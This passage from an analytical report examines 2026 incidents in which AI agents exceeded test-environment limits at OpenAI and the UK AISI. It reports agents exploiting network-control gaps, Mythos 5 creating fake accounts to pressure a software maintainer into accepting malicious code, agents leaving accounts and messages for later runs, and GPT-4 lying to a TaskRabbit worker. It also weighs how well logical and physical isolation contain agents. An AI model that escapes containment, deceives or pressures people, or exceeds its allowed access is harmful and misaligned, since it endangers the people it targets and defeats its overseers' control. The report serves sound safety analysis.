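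The September incident was much smaller than July's but may be the most informative. OpenAI had announced tighter security for its test environments on 18 August. It had recent experience of failure, plenty of money and strong reasons to fix the problem, yet an agent still found what the company called "a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

In October, OpenAI went further and said it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). How much this helps depends on how OpenAI enforces it, because the agent in September was already forbidden to use the internet. If OpenAI has removed the physical connection, the new rule should hold against an agent acting alone. If it has only changed the settings on connected machines, another gap may turn up.

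According to AISI's *Incident Report*, by contrast, no agent broke out of the test environment, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. There was no barrier between the agents and the people they targeted. The agents used their access for purposes nobody had intended, which is the main danger with a deployed agent.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they happened. The unsanctioned behaviour ran from 25 July until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access.

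One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. This is an early sign that agents can save progress between attempts, which greatly reduces how many attempts they need.

### Pressure on people

In the most serious part of AISI's incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created fake accounts and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

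Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the incident its clearest example of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so. If the maintainer had given in, they would have been a deceived helper. The agent began the task alone and then sought help, so an organisation cannot assume that an agent will work alone just because nobody has offered to help it.

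Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (about 3%). These rates may not carry over to ordinary work. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. If AISI is right, this would be a problem on high-security networks, where controls are meant to make an intruder's task nearly impossible.

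The agent may also have thought its victims were imaginary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often concluded, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the test. But it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies. A network's owner therefore cannot assume an agent will respect a limit just because it gives the right answer when asked about it.

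One refusal is weak evidence that people will resist. If half of all maintainers would have given in, a single test would end in refusal half the time. AISI says that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer of XZ Utils eventually gave in to similar pressure from people.

Outside AISI's tests, Milli Chronicle (2026) describes a study of reported incidents in everyday use, including some in which AI systems tried to influence or pressure users. Such reports can show that this behavior occurs but not how often, since people seldom report an agent that behaved normally.

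Evidence of agents hiring people is even scarcer. The best-known example dates from 2023, when an early version of GPT-4 asked a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher did the model's clicking and typing, so the model had little independence. Today's agents can use a browser without such help. Persuading a cleared employee to carry a drive out of a guarded building would be much harder than paying someone a few dollars to solve a puzzle, and researchers do not appear to have published a test of anything close to that.

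### Connected machines and separate ones

Every barrier that agents are known to have got past in these cases was a form of logical separation. In OpenAI's test environments and on Zero Energy, the software or its configuration contained an error. Several organisations have had similar problems, and OpenAI's returned after a determined effort to fix them. This is strong evidence against relying on software isolation alone to contain a capable agent.

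There is much less evidence about physical separation. None of the ranges included an air gap, a cross-domain guard, a key that someone had to fetch from a safe, a help desk to persuade, or a courier to wait for. Nobody has published an attempt by an AI agent to get past these controls, so the absence of failures does not prove that they are strong.

The incidents do carry an indirect warning for people who run isolated networks. OpenAI twice believed, wrongly, that its agents had no route to the internet. Network operators could make the same mistake if they have forgotten a maintenance link. Agents that will test one idea after another for 15 hours, at a cost of $168, are much more likely to find that link than a human intruder, who might get bored first.
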